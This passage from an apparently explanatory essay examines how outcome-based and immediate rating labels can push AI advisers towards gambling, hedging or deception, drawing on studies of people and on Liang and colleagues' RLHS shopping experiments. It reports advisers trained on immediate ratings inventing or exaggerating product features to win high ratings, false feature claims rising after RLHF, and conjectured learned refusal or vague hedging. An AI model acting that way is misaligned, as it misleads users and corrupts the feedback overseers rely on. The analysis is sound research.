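After one round, the £800 threshold does better than the unbiased mark because it distinguishes more sharply between the options. The £500 threshold helps slightly at first by reducing recommendations of the poor gamble, but further rounds move all the advice to the safe option and lower the mean below its starting value. Improvement in one round therefore doesn't guarantee improvement in the next.

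Suppose the good gamble is not available, and the adviser recommends the safe option and the poor gamble equally often. The mean payment is £575. If the developer keeps only results of £800 or more, every example kept recommends the gamble, so after one round the adviser recommends nothing else and the mean falls to £550. Further rounds can't fix this, because the adviser no longer recommends the safe option. With the unbiased mark, the safe option's share rises to 52% and the mean to £576.

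The developer could not detect this problem from Russo's measure of change. Under the £800 rule, the success rate doubles from 27.5% to 55%, and the policy changes by exactly the amount that such an improvement implies. A large change shows that the adviser now gets the mark more often, which in this case means that it has become worse at earning money.

Russo illustrates the same trade-off with 100 arms that give rewards between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine arms average 0.5, but their rewards are mostly near 0 or 1. The remaining arm averages 0.9, and its rewards stay close to that average. The starting policy chooses every arm equally often.

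With the unbiased mark, one round raises the good arm's share only from 1% to 1.8%. A moderately high threshold works better. If success means more than 0.8, the good arm succeeds 92% of the time and a typical volatile arm (one in the middle of Russo's range) about 30%. At a threshold of 0.99, the good arm succeeds only 1.5% of the time and the volatile arm 6.4%, so training moves the policy away from the best arm. The typical volatile arm starts to succeed more often than the good arm at a threshold of about 0.97.

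So a developer who raises the standard for success may see faster progress for a while and then end up with an adviser that gambles. When that happens depends on how the results of every option vary, which a developer would seldom know for advice about jobs or investments. The unbiased mark avoids this risk but makes learning slow, and slower still if the scale must include large losses. If results could range from −£1,000 to £1,000, one round would raise the safe option's share only from 50% to 50.8%.

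It also needs a number for what each result was worth to the person. If a person marks advice as a success or failure after seeing the result, outcome bias affects the mark, and Russo's guarantee covers only how often people approve. A threshold for approval can mislead an adviser even if the developer discards no failures, as the earlier thumbs-up calculations show. Russo proves that success conditioning with new data after every small step moves the policy in the same direction as the standard policy-gradient method. The pull towards gambles therefore comes from the threshold, and a developer can't avoid it just by switching to ordinary reinforcement learning with the same mark.

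### Luck after the last word

Russo uses language models as an example of a process without luck. A model writes by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text, and each choice only adds that piece to the text, so the same choices always produce the same text. If success means correctly answering a mathematics problem, the same text will also succeed every time.

Luck affects the result of advice after the adviser has given it, when the person acts on it and the adviser has no more choices to make. Training on successes can teach the adviser to repeat the advice that came before a good result, but not to reproduce the luck.

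Russo's theorem allows for chance events, so this does not break the guarantee. The guarantee depends on how often each piece of advice succeeds across everyone who might receive it, and an unbiased mark makes that rate follow the average payment. In practice, a long answer rarely appears twice, so a developer may have only one result for each text. The model has to learn from many differently worded answers that recommended much the same thing. A developer could group those answers and average their results, much as ESPER does, or remove the effect of luck from the label in some other way before training.

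A consultation that lasts for weeks is harder because the person's replies and the events between conversations depend partly on chance, so luck enters between the adviser's answers as well as after them. Records of successful consultations would then include advice that worked only because of something that happened later. For example, an adviser might tell someone to resign before finding a new job, and the person might report an unexpected offer in their next message. Paster and colleagues name conversation as one of the realistic tasks in which they would expect return-conditioned models to behave unexpectedly.

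None of these experiments tested an adviser of this kind. Paster and colleagues trained small networks on records of simple games, and Russo's examples are calculations. A current language model has learned a good deal about odds before any such training, so a few lucky examples that would mislead a network trained from scratch might not mislead it. The calculations show the direction of the training's effect, but not its size in a large model.

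### Choosing the best-looking option

Many developers collect several answers and keep the one with the best rating, rather than setting a fixed threshold. If the rating is just the payment, this can act like a high threshold. Suppose the adviser recommends the safe option to five people and the poor gamble to five others, and the developer keeps the best result. The gamble pays at least once in 98% of such batches, so the example kept almost always recommends it.

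Averaging more ratings helps less than one might expect. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, even if each estimate is right on average. This happens because the choice favours options that happened to be overestimated. The same applies to outcome bias even if it averages out, because the highest-rated advice in a set will usually have had some luck.

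In the simplest case, three options are all worth zero and the estimates of their values have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so whoever relies on it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The disappointment shrinks as the true values get further apart. When they are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time (Smith and Winkler, 2007). Their original paper gave the disappointment as 0.22 because of an error in the simulation.

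When some estimates are noisier than others, the curse favours the noisier options. If every estimate is equally noisy, it makes the winner look too good but doesn't favour any type of option. Suppose that ten options are equally good, and the errors for one of them are three times as large as for the others. That option will have the highest estimate about 31% of the time, rather than the 10% expected if all the errors were the same size. It is also the most likely to have the lowest estimate, but that doesn't affect the choice of a developer who keeps only the highest.

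An adviser's training data will often contain ratings that vary with luck for gambles but not for guaranteed payments. A developer might compare the safe option with ten separate gambles, each with the same odds as the poor gamble, by trying every option ten times and averaging the payments. There is a 95% chance that at least one gamble will look better than the safe option. With 100 tries each, the chance is still about 76%.

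The same bias affects companies that test many product changes and launch the ones that did best. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that the estimated effects of the launched changes are often too high. Like Smith and Winkler, they propose a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the effect expected before the test and moves noisier estimates further.

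For the ten gambles, suppose the developer knows from experience that the true averages of such gambles lie around £550, with a standard deviation of £50. An average over ten tries has an error with a standard deviation of about £157. The correction gives the new result a weight of

50² ÷ (50² + 157²) = 0.09

A gamble that averaged £800 over ten tries therefore gets a corrected estimate of about £573, which still ranks it below the safe option. The correction depends on a reasonable guess about what similar advice is usually worth. If the developer wrongly assumed that the true averages varied by £300, the weight would be 0.78, the estimate would be about £746, and the adviser would learn to recommend the gamble.

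## Blame for bad results and the pull towards hedging

If raters punish bad results more than they reward good ones, an adviser can raise its average rating by taking fewer risks or by giving answers that no result can count against. This is hedging, which means giving safe or vague advice, or none, to avoid blame when bolder or clearer advice has a higher expected value. There is good evidence that people hedge when others judge them. The case that an AI adviser would learn to hedge from hindsight labels is weaker and rests largely on calculation.

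### Answers that escape a bad result

Suppose someone asks which of the three offers in the earlier example to take: the good gamble (a 70% chance of £1,000), the safe option (£600 for certain) or the poor gamble (a 55% chance of £1,000). An adviser could hedge in five ways:

| Form of hedging | What the adviser might write | What a bad result would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or customary option | "Take the £600." | The advice, but bad results are rare |
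| Vague wording | "The first gamble could do well, though there are risks." | Very little, because the words fit either result |
| List without a recommendation | The odds and advantages of all three offers | The person's choice from the list |
| Refusal | "I can't advise on financial decisions." | Nothing the adviser wrote |
| Handing the decision back | "Only you can decide what matters to you." | The person's choice |

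Only the safe or customary option commits the adviser to a result. It can still be rated lower, as it was by Baron and Hershey's students when the rejected gamble would have won. The other four leave the rater with no result to blame on the adviser, just as a shopper who buys nothing after reading an answer has no purchase to regret.

What the adviser learns from such answers depends on the mark they get instead. Suppose a rater gives +1 when advice turns out well, −k when it turns out badly, and 0 when there is no result to judge. Recommending the good gamble then scores, on average,

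0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × k

The average score is above zero only if k is less than 2.33. At 2.25, the weight that Wang and colleagues used for loss aversion, it is 0.025, so clear advice scores barely more than a refusal. At 3 it is −0.2, and the adviser learns to refuse. Someone who then picked one of the three offers at random would get £617 on average, £83 less than the good gamble's average.

Raters may also dislike unhelpful answers. If they score a refusal at −0.5, recommending the good gamble scores higher until k reaches 4. Refusing therefore scores higher only if raters mind a bad result much more than an unhelpful answer.

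The pull towards hedging also depends on the training method. Success conditioning can encourage gambling, and it also discourages refusal if refusals never count as successes, because they are then left out of the training examples. If a developer trains a reward model only on answers with known results, the model has to estimate scores for other answers from their resemblance to those.

### Defensive doctors and managers

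In defensive medicine, doctors choose tests or treatments that the patient does not need, to protect themselves from blame or lawsuits. *C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) cites a 2005 study by Studdert and others in which 93% of US doctors reported doing this in some form, such as ordering unnecessary scans, antibiotics or surgery. A doctor who did it once would count, so the figure doesn't show how much care it affects. *C. Y. A* also cites an estimate that defensive decisions account for 30% of US health spending. The estimate comes from a 2009 working paper by the company Jackson Healthcare, and the paper's title suggests that it reports physicians' opinions.

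Raters can encourage defensive medicine even without outcome bias. In Baron and Hershey's study of advice, students again favoured the X-ray that could not change the woman's treatment. They predicted that a physician who ordered it would score about 76 out of 100 for future competence, and one who did not would score 47, so a physician who wanted more patients would have reason to order the useless test. The gap was about as large when the woman turned out not to have cancer, so blame for a missed cancer cannot explain it.

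Artinger and colleagues asked managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. They defined a defensive decision as choosing an option that protects the decision-maker over the one that is best for the organisation. The 950 managers who answered reported 2.5 such decisions on average. Four in five reported at least one, and 17% reported at least half.

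These figures could be too low. Senior managers passed the invitation down through six levels, and those who feared what their subordinates would report may not have forwarded it. People may also be reluctant to admit to such decisions.

However, many of the decisions had little to do with uncertain results. Of the 298 relevant examples that managers gave, 35% were about avoiding conflict and 19% about giving in to superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague he was fairly sure would harm the team, because he wanted to avoid a confrontation. That confrontation would have been immediate, whereas an adviser that hedges is avoiding a bad rating that may never come. Unlike doctors, most managers did not see legal consequences as an important cause.

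Managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their teams looked for the causes of failures instead of someone to blame (correlation −0.31). They also reported slightly fewer if they felt able to raise problems with their own superiors (−0.15). Artinger and colleagues conclude that organisations should reward a good process over a good result. But a one-time survey can't show that blame caused the defensive decisions, and an unhappy manager might report more of both. The paper's text also links experience to fewer defensive decisions, while its regression table shows the opposite sign.

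Defensive choices can be risky. Artinger and colleagues give the example of a manager before the 2008 financial crisis who thinks an investment is overvalued but buys it because everyone else is buying. The purchase exposes the company to more risk but protects the manager, because few people will blame someone for a mistake that the whole industry made.

### Safety in numbers

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled this kind of copying. Managers in their model may imitate other managers' investments and ignore valuable information of their own, which is inefficient for society but can be rational for managers who care about their reputations. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in lecture slides titled *Reputational Herding*, calls the mechanism sharing the blame. Smart managers all see part of the same truth, so they tend to be wrong at the same time, and a mistake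 that others also made is weaker evidence of incompetence.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers can herd even if able managers don't make the same mistakes. For example, suppose half of all managers are able and judge an investment's prospects correctly 90% of the time, while the rest are right 50% of the time. Nobody, including the managers, knows who is able. The investment has a 60% chance of being good, in which case it gains £100. Otherwise it loses £200.

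The first manager sees good signs and invests. Everyone else can infer what he saw, which raises the chance that the investment is good to 78%. The second manager sees bad signs, which bring the chance back down to 60%. Investing would now lose £20 on average (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200), so she should decline.

Her employers will eventually learn whether the investment was good. If they take her choice as a sign of what she saw, they will think it 64% likely that she is able if the choice proves right, and 17% likely if it proves wrong. Her expected reputation is therefore

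- if she invests: 0.6 × 64% + 0.4 × 17% = 45%
- if she declines: 0.4 × 64% + 0.6 × 17% = 36%

She does better by investing, even though her own information tells against it. Employers who understand this can learn nothing from her choice, because she would have invested whatever she saw.

For symmetric signals like those here, Scharfstein and Stein had in effect assumed that the investment started with a 50% chance of being good. The second manager's bad signs then bring the chance back to 50%, so both choices give her the same expected reputation, and only shared mistakes can lead her to copy. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that with almost any other starting chance, she will sometimes copy even without shared mistakes.

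Nobody in this example has outcome bias. The employers know less than the manager, so they use the result to judge the manager's ability, as Bayes' rule requires. Removing outcome bias would therefore not remove the incentive to give customary advice, as long as raters use results to guess how good the adviser is. The incentive disappears if raters can see everything the adviser knew and judge the advice on that alone.

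Data on financial analysts partly fit the model. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, even allowing for accuracy, over bold forecasts that departed from the consensus. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts with more experience and a better record were more likely to make bold forecasts. A secure reputation may have made them less afraid of being wrong alone, but they may also have had better information and so more reason to disagree.

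Career rewards can also favour one kind of boldness, optimism. Hong and Kubik (2003) found in *Analyzing the Analysts* that, among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to make good career moves. When an analyst's own firm had underwritten the shares, these moves depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. An employer with shares to sell has a reason to reward optimism. The user ratings used to train OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update may have had a similar effect.

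### Choosing with the verdict in mind

Outcome bias can affect a decision before there is any result if people expect to judge themselves by it later. *Prospective Outcome Bias* (Lewis and Simmons, 2020) reports nine experiments that tested this idea. In the first, 403 people imagined having tickets for a $200 prize and paying $10 for ten more, which raised their chance of winning by ten percentage points and so were worth $20 on average. The extra tickets never affected the result, but people rated the decision to buy them 4.59 out of 7 if they won and 3.18 if they lost.

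If people anticipate this, they should pay more to improve chances that are already good, because they will probably win and feel that the cost was justified. Lewis and Simmons express this as a weighted average:

willingness to pay = (1 − w) × value of the improvement + w × value of the final chance

With w = 0.2 and a $10 prize, a person would pay $2.60 to raise the chance of winning from 80% to 90% but only $1.20 to raise it from 10% to 20%, although each increase adds $1 to the expected winnings.

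In the second experiment, 158 people could improve their chances of winning real prizes by repeatedly typing "ab". For a $5 gift card, typing it 110 times raised the chance from 3% to 15%, or from 85% to 97%. Across all the prizes, the odds that people agreed to type were 3.45 times as high when their chance of winning started high as when it started low. The effect was smaller in imagined decisions about lawsuits, medical treatment and business investments (an odds ratio of 1.48).

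Later experiments tested other explanations. One was that people dislike discovering that their effort was wasted, which is more likely when they will probably lose. But the effect persisted (odds ratio 2.11) when everyone knew that they would learn whether their typing had made a difference. Another was that people are more sensitive to differences between high probabilities than between low ones. Lewis and Simmons asked 140 people how much they would pay to improve their chances, and how much they would pay to enter separate draws at each of the same chances. People offered about 45 cents more to improve a high chance than a low one. Their prices for the separate draws implied a difference of only 6 cents, which was not statistically significant.

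Another experiment, with 373 people, linked the effect directly to outcome bias. The more people expected a result to change their feelings about a decision, the more strongly they preferred improving chances that were already high. People who expected no difference had no such preference.

In the last experiment, people preferred a small increase in the chance of a large prize to a larger increase in the chance of a small one, even when the two increases were worth the same. Caution alone doesn't explain this, because someone who only wanted to avoid failure would not favour a larger prize for its size. The participants judged only their own decisions, so the experiments don't show what they would do to avoid blame from others.

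An adviser rated by results could nevertheless learn a similar pattern. Suppose that following its advice raises one person's chance of success from 80% to 90% and another's from 10% to 20%. The advice helps both equally. If raters give +1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for an evasive answer, clear advice averages 0.8 with the first person and −0.6 with the second. The adviser learns to help the person who would probably have succeeded anyway and to be evasive with the other. A developer could prevent this by scoring each evasive answer at the person's expected average without advice (0.6 and −0.8 here), but that requires a good estimate of what would have happened.

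### What the gamble ratings would teach

Baron and Hershey's money gambles allow a similar calculation with ratings that people actually gave. The earlier calculation for the certain $200, which weighted students' ratings by the gamble's chances of winning and losing, extends to the other two choices between a certain sum and a gamble:

| Choice offered | Mean payment from gamble | Average rating of gamble | Average rating of certain sum |
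|---|---|---|---|
| $200 for certain, or 80% chance of $300 | $240 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| $100 for certain, or 50% chance of $200 | $100 | −3.0 | 15.3 |
| $20 for certain, or 10% chance of $200 | $20 | −3.6 | 14.0 |

The table can't include the experiment's remaining choice, between a 25% chance of $200 and a 20% chance of $300, because students never saw the 25% chance fail.

An adviser trained on these averages would recommend the certain sum every time. In the first choice, this costs the man $40 on average. In the other two, it costs him nothing because both options pay the same on average, yet gambling was rated about 18 points worse on a 60-point scale, as if it were a serious mistake.

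As before, these ratings mix outcome bias with dislike of risk, and the two can't be separated because nobody rated the advice without knowing the result. If the man's satisfaction grew with the square root of the payment, the certain $200 would be the right advice (14.1, against an average of 13.9 for the gamble). Such strong caution over $200 seems excessive because he has a steady job, but students may have sincerely thought it wise.

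The existing ratings suggest that dislike of risk was enough to make students rate taking the certain sum above gambling. They gave the man 9.3 for taking the certain $200 when the gamble would have won, and 7.5 for taking the gamble and winning $300. A rater who looked only at the money would have preferred the winning gamble.

If students hadn't known the result, they might have given each choice a rating somewhere between its ratings after good and bad news. On that assumption, the gamble would score between −6.5 and 7.5, and the certain $200 between 9.3 and 15.1. The certain $200 would lead by 1.8 to 21.6 points, compared with 5.8 in the actual averages, so outcome bias might have added up to 4 points to its lead or taken off almost 16. We can't tell which from the ratings, but on the same assumption, hiding the results from raters would not have changed the adviser's recommendation.

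### Hedging and honest uncertainty

An adviser can state uncertainty without hedging. "This has a 70% chance of paying £1,000, and I would take it" admits that the advice may fail, but the person still knows what to do. A developer can also check the stated probability over many cases, for example by squaring its difference from the result (1 if the gamble pays, 0 if not). The lower the average, the better the forecast. For the good gamble, stating the true 70% gives

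0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, stating 70% gives an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Stating 50% or 90% gives 0.25, so an adviser gains nothing on average by sounding less or more certain than it should. A phrase such as "could do well" can't be scored this way because it contains no number. But an adviser that could choose which questions to answer with a number might still hedge by choosing easy ones, since a correctly stated 99% chance scores about 0.01 on average.

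Asking a question or listing options can also be good advice. An adviser that doesn't know how much the person dislikes risk has a reason to ask before choosing between the good gamble and the safe option. If it would give the same recommendation whatever the answer, the question only delays the advice. A list can be helpful to an expert, who loses nothing if they can work out the best option from it, but the same list can be a hedge for a beginner, who would lose £83 on average by choosing at random.

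### From people to language models

The experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, described earlier, showed that training can change a language model's attitude to risk. Neither used hindsight labels, but they make it plausible that such labels could teach an adviser to prefer the safe option. The labels might also make it vaguer or more likely to refuse, but this is a conjecture based on the calculations above and on studies of people.

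The comparison with people is imperfect because doctors and managers can foresee blame and change their decisions to avoid it, while a model can learn to hedge without foreseeing it. If a model already gives evasive answers sometimes, and those answers score higher than clear ones, training makes them more common.

A high refusal rate is not enough to show that this has happened, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and a model may extend that lesson to harmless ones. A better test would offer the adviser gambles with the same mean payment but different chances of failure, such as a 70% chance of £1,000 and a 90% chance of £778, each against a certain £600. An adviser that maximises expected value should recommend both gambles equally readily. When the chance of failure is higher, an adviser that only dislikes risk would recommend the £600 more often, and one that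 avoids blame by being evasive would more often decline to recommend either option.

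## Tests of hindsight feedback on AI advisers

Liang and colleagues trained shopping advisers on hindsight labels and compared them with advisers trained on ratings given as soon as the conversation ended. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), led to more truthful advice and better purchases. But a customer's result depended mainly on whether a product had a particular feature, and the adviser could usually look that up. The tests therefore show little about good advice that still often fails.

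### How an adviser gains from false hopes

In one example, a customer who wants a television with 8K resolution asks a shop's chatbot which of three sets has it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely says that two do, while the one trained with hindsight correctly says that none does.

A customer who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to predict how the advice will turn out, using information that comes mostly from the chatbot. The chatbot can therefore raise its rating either by giving better advice or by making the customer too hopeful. Liang and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once somebody optimises for it. The advisers they trained on immediate ratings often invented or exaggerated good features and left out or played down bad ones.

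Lang and others argued in 2024 that training can reward deception when raters see only part of what an AI system did. Liang and colleagues instead look at what people do after the conversation, such as buying the wrong television, and what they lose as a result.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Their theory separates the conversation from a later period in which the person acts on the advice. The true value of the advice is the sum of the person's rewards in that later period, with each further step counting for a little less. A rater can estimate this value in two ways:

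- Foresight value is the reward that the person expects over the next N steps, given what they believe at the end of the conversation.
- Hindsight value is the reward that the person has received by the time those N steps are over.

Suppose an adviser recommends the poor gamble from the earlier example, which has a 55% chance of paying £1,000, but claims the chance is 90%. A trusting person's foresight value is £900, more than the £700 that an honest description of the good gamble would produce. The hindsight value is either £1,000 or nothing, and averages £550 whatever the adviser claimed. Hindsight therefore removes the reward for lying about the odds, but it also makes the rating depend on luck.

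Liang and colleagues first prove that a limited period of hindsight is nearly as good as an unlimited one for comparing two advisers. If γ is the factor by which each further step shrinks a reward, the error in the difference between the advisers' average values is at most

γ^(N+1) × (largest possible reward − smallest possible reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit is 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. The proof assumes only that rewards are bounded, because the error comes entirely from rewards the rater has not yet seen.

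They then apply the same reasoning to a rater who compares two conversations. This theorem assumes that the rater starts both with the same information and knows exactly what rewards they have received. It also assumes that the rater chooses by the standard formula for reward models given earlier, with the scores replaced by the rater's total rewards multiplied by a constant. As N grows, the rater's choices approach those of an ideal rater who sees everything that follows from the advice.

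Even the ideal rater sees only one course of events for each conversation. As in the earlier calculation, a rater who is consistent enough still rates the poor gamble above the safe option in most comparisons. The first proof avoids this problem because it compares averages over all possible events, which a rater labeling a single conversation does not see.

In the abstract of the 2026 version, Liang and colleagues add that the theory holds even if the outcomes come from the adviser's own model of the world. Simulated outcomes can help, because the adviser can't change them by persuading the customer of something false. But the limit given above has no term for mistakes in the simulation. For example, if the poor gamble paid 75% of the time in the simulation, even perfect averaging would teach the adviser to prefer it to the good one.

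### Training with simulated customers

Exposing real people to bad purchases for the sake of training would be expensive and ethically doubtful, so Liang and colleagues simulated the customers as well. Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, played the customer, and the smaller Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B were the advisers. Each label came from four steps:

1. The customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and talks to the chatbots of two shops, each of which offers three versions of the product.
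2. The customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. The system reveals whether the purchase has the required feature.
4. The customer chooses the shop whose service was more satisfactory.

For immediate labels, they left out the third step. They also tried two amounts of hindsight. With partial hindsight, the customer learns only part of the outcome, as a real buyer would, while with oracle hindsight the customer learns all of it. They trained each adviser on 10,000 comparisons and tested it on 1,200 other cases.

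They scored each customer's decision by its true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, buying an item without the required feature scores −1, and buying one with the feature scores 1. If the customer also cares about price, a suitable purchase instead scores the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. Paying $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest 8K television cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

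The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings rescaled from −1 to 1. DPO trains the adviser on a fixed set of comparisons, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has it write new answers for a reward model to score.

| Training method | Labels | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
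| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An adviser that always told customers to buy nothing would have a utility of 0. The advisers trained on immediate labels therefore left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing, while earning almost perfect ratings. Training with PPO did more harm than training with DPO, perhaps because an adviser that keeps writing new answers has more chances to find ones that raise false hopes.

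Partial hindsight still worked when Llama-2-7B itself replaced the larger model as the simulator. The smaller model simulated outcomes less accurately, but with PPO, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This supports the claim that the simulation need not be perfect, at least when the outcome is as simple as whether a television has 8K.

Liang and colleagues built similar tests for restaurant recommendations and online courses. Each option had eight attributes, such as fresh pasta or a recognised certificate, which its description gave as present, absent or unspecified. They report in their 2026 abstract that hindsight substantially improved on ordinary RLHF across the three settings.

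The training also affected tasks unrelated to shopping. In a test of whether a model can recognise made-up answers to questions, Llama-3-8B scored 0.57 before training, 0.50 after training on immediate labels and 0.58 after training with hindsight. Training with hindsight mainly avoided the drop that immediate labels caused, and improved little on the original model.

Liang and colleagues checked the simulated customer by showing ten of the training cases to people, with 30 people per case. The model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten cases, and 95% of its purchasing decisions matched theirs. Ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 69%, and a majority vote doesn't show how much people disagreed. The check also cannot show whether the model reacts to good and bad luck as people do.

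### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained advisers on 200 people in the United States, recruited through the website Prolific. The advisers were two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained by DPO, one on immediate labels and the other on partial hindsight. For each of ten shopping cases, the researchers randomly assigned ten people to each adviser.

Participants received a requirement and a list of products whose features they couldn't see. They could ask the chatbot about the feature and the price, then buy one product or none. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, non-buyers learned nothing new, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and Liang and colleagues counted a return as regret.

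| Average | Adviser trained on immediate labels | Adviser trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who collected only the immediate ratings would have thought the two advisers equally good. Those ratings were unrelated to true utility among people who used the first adviser, but significantly related to it among those who used the second. The proportion of false answers fell from 80% to zero across the ten cases.

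If every purchase scored either 1 or −1, the means and standard deviations also imply that about 78% of people bought something with the first adviser and 54% with the second, and that unsuitable purchases fell from 47% to 6%. Lower scores for overpriced products would change these figures. On this rough estimate, the second adviser helped partly by leading more people to buy nothing, which was often the right decision.

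Liang and colleagues used answers that the models had generated before the conversations, so the study, despite its 200 participants, in effect tested each adviser on only ten sets of answers. The very small p-values (4 × 10⁻⁸ for the ratings after the result) therefore overstate how certain the findings are for new cases. Participants also received a flat $1.10 for a task of about five minutes and did not need the products, so a bad purchase cost them nothing.

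### Why luck hardly mattered

In these tests, a disappointing purchase was usually the adviser's fault. The adviser knew most of the products' features and the customer did not, so a customer who lowered the rating after discovering a false claim was drawing a fair conclusion about what the adviser had known, not showing outcome bias.

On the rough estimate above, 6% of people made an unsuitable purchase with the hindsight-trained adviser and 47% with the other. By Bayes' rule, someone who started with even odds about which adviser they had, and then bought an unsuitable product, should multiply the odds that it was the hindsight-trained one by about 0.12. A failed gamble was weaker evidence in the earlier example of competent and incompetent advisers, where good advice often failed too. It multiplied the odds that the adviser was competent by 0.67.

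To detect outcome bias, Liang and colleagues would have needed cases in which the adviser was honest and chose well but was unlucky. If ratings had fallen after those cases too, the training would have penalized good advice. The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 does not measure outcome bias, because most of it was probably a justified response to false information.

Hindsight labels could still be better than immediate ones when luck matters, because they remove the reward for misstating the odds. Whether this benefit outweighs the harm from outcome bias depends on how often the adviser would mislead people and how often good advice fails. A test that leaves out luck can't show which effect is larger.

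### Features that nobody had specified

Some product descriptions in the tests left out features, so it was uncertain whether the products had them. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K. Set A cost $1,860 and set C cost $1,438, and both had 8K. Set B cost $1,010, but its resolution was unspecified. The adviser trained on immediate labels claimed that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. The adviser trained with hindsight recommended C.

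Whether that is better advice depends on how likely B is to have 8K. Liang and colleagues do not explain how their utility rule scores a purchase when the feature is unspecified. Suppose the system set at random, after the purchase, whether B had 8K, with a known probability p that it did. Buying B would then score 2p − 1 on average. Buying C would score 1 if B lacked 8K and 1,010 ÷ 1,438 = 0.70 if B had it, because the customer could have paid less. Recommending B would therefore be better only if p were above 87%.

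Comparing single results instead could teach the adviser to recommend the worse option. If p were 70%, buying B would score 0.40 on average and buying C would score 0.79. But a customer who saw one result from a shop that recommended B and one from a shop that recommended C would prefer the first shop 70% of the time, so the adviser would learn to recommend B. It would make the same mistake for any p between 50% and 87%.

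If the system instead treated every unspecified feature as missing, B would always score −1. The adviser would then learn to be too cautious rather than to gamble, and would never recommend B even if 95% of televisions like it had 8K.

Liang and colleagues do not report how many results they simulated for each piece of advice. In the procedure they describe, the customer makes one decision and learns its outcome once. One outcome is enough if the television always has 8K or always lacks it, since buying it again would give the same result. If the feature varied at random between purchases, a developer would need to average many simulated results to estimate how good the advice was.

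A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), measured how immediate ratings affect what an adviser claims about unknown features. They took 1,200 shopping cases and made three versions of each, in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it or had no information about it. Another language model then classified the adviser's claims. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

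| What the adviser knew about the feature | Claimed it was present, before RLHF | Claimed it was present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the feature was unspecified, the adviser said so 62.3% of the time before training and 9.7% afterwards. The model did not seem to have become much worse at judging which features were present, and its estimates changed less than how often it reported them.

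Immediate ratings thus encouraged false claims most when the adviser should have expressed doubt, which is also when luck matters. But this experiment compared the original model with one trained on immediate ratings, so it did not show whether hindsight labels would teach an adviser to state such doubts accurately or only to avoid products that might lead to complaints.

### What customers never find out

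A customer who buys nothing never discovers that a suitable product was available. In the study with 200 people, an adviser that wrongly discouraged a good purchase therefore left the customer with no bad result to see, so discouraging purchases could be a form of hedging. Comparing two shops during training reduces this risk, because a customer who bought a suitable product from one shop will probably prefer that shop to one where they bought nothing.

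Buyers can also miss a better option. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Machines A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The hindsight-trained adviser mentioned only A and claimed it was the only suitable option. The customer bought A, which scores 0.81 on the utility rule, and found nothing wrong with it.

Partial hindsight could not correct this omission because the customer learned nothing about B. Oracle hindsight would have revealed the omission, but people seldom get that much information outside a simulation. Someone who turns down a job rarely learns how it would have gone. If they do, the rejected option's result may bias the rating, as it did in Baron and Hershey's money gambles.

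### Training on later results elsewhere

*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to improve users' well-being, notes that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes and that these are hard to turn into the frequent signals training needs. A user can rate a conversation as soon as it ends, but the result of a career change might take years to become clear.

Some developers use people's reactions within the conversation instead. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small language model that learns from user feedback while it works, in tests that include simulated shoppers. A second model checks whether each reaction is a clear verdict on the assistant's result and, if so, scores the attempt from 0 (wrong) to 100 (exactly right). It is instructed to treat thanks for the effort, rather than the result, as unclear. A comment that the assistant had chosen sensibly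 but been unlucky might therefore produce no score, although it would help separate the decision from the luck.

In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) of the company Oro AI trained a model in a setting where results are delayed and partly random. Their simulator, SMB Bench, puts a model in charge of a wholesaler's fresh produce buying for 90 days. Suppliers may deliver late or cancel, and restaurants that receive too little may order less for weeks afterwards. The model runs the business itself instead of advising someone, and a program calculates the profit, so no rater's outcome bias affects the score.

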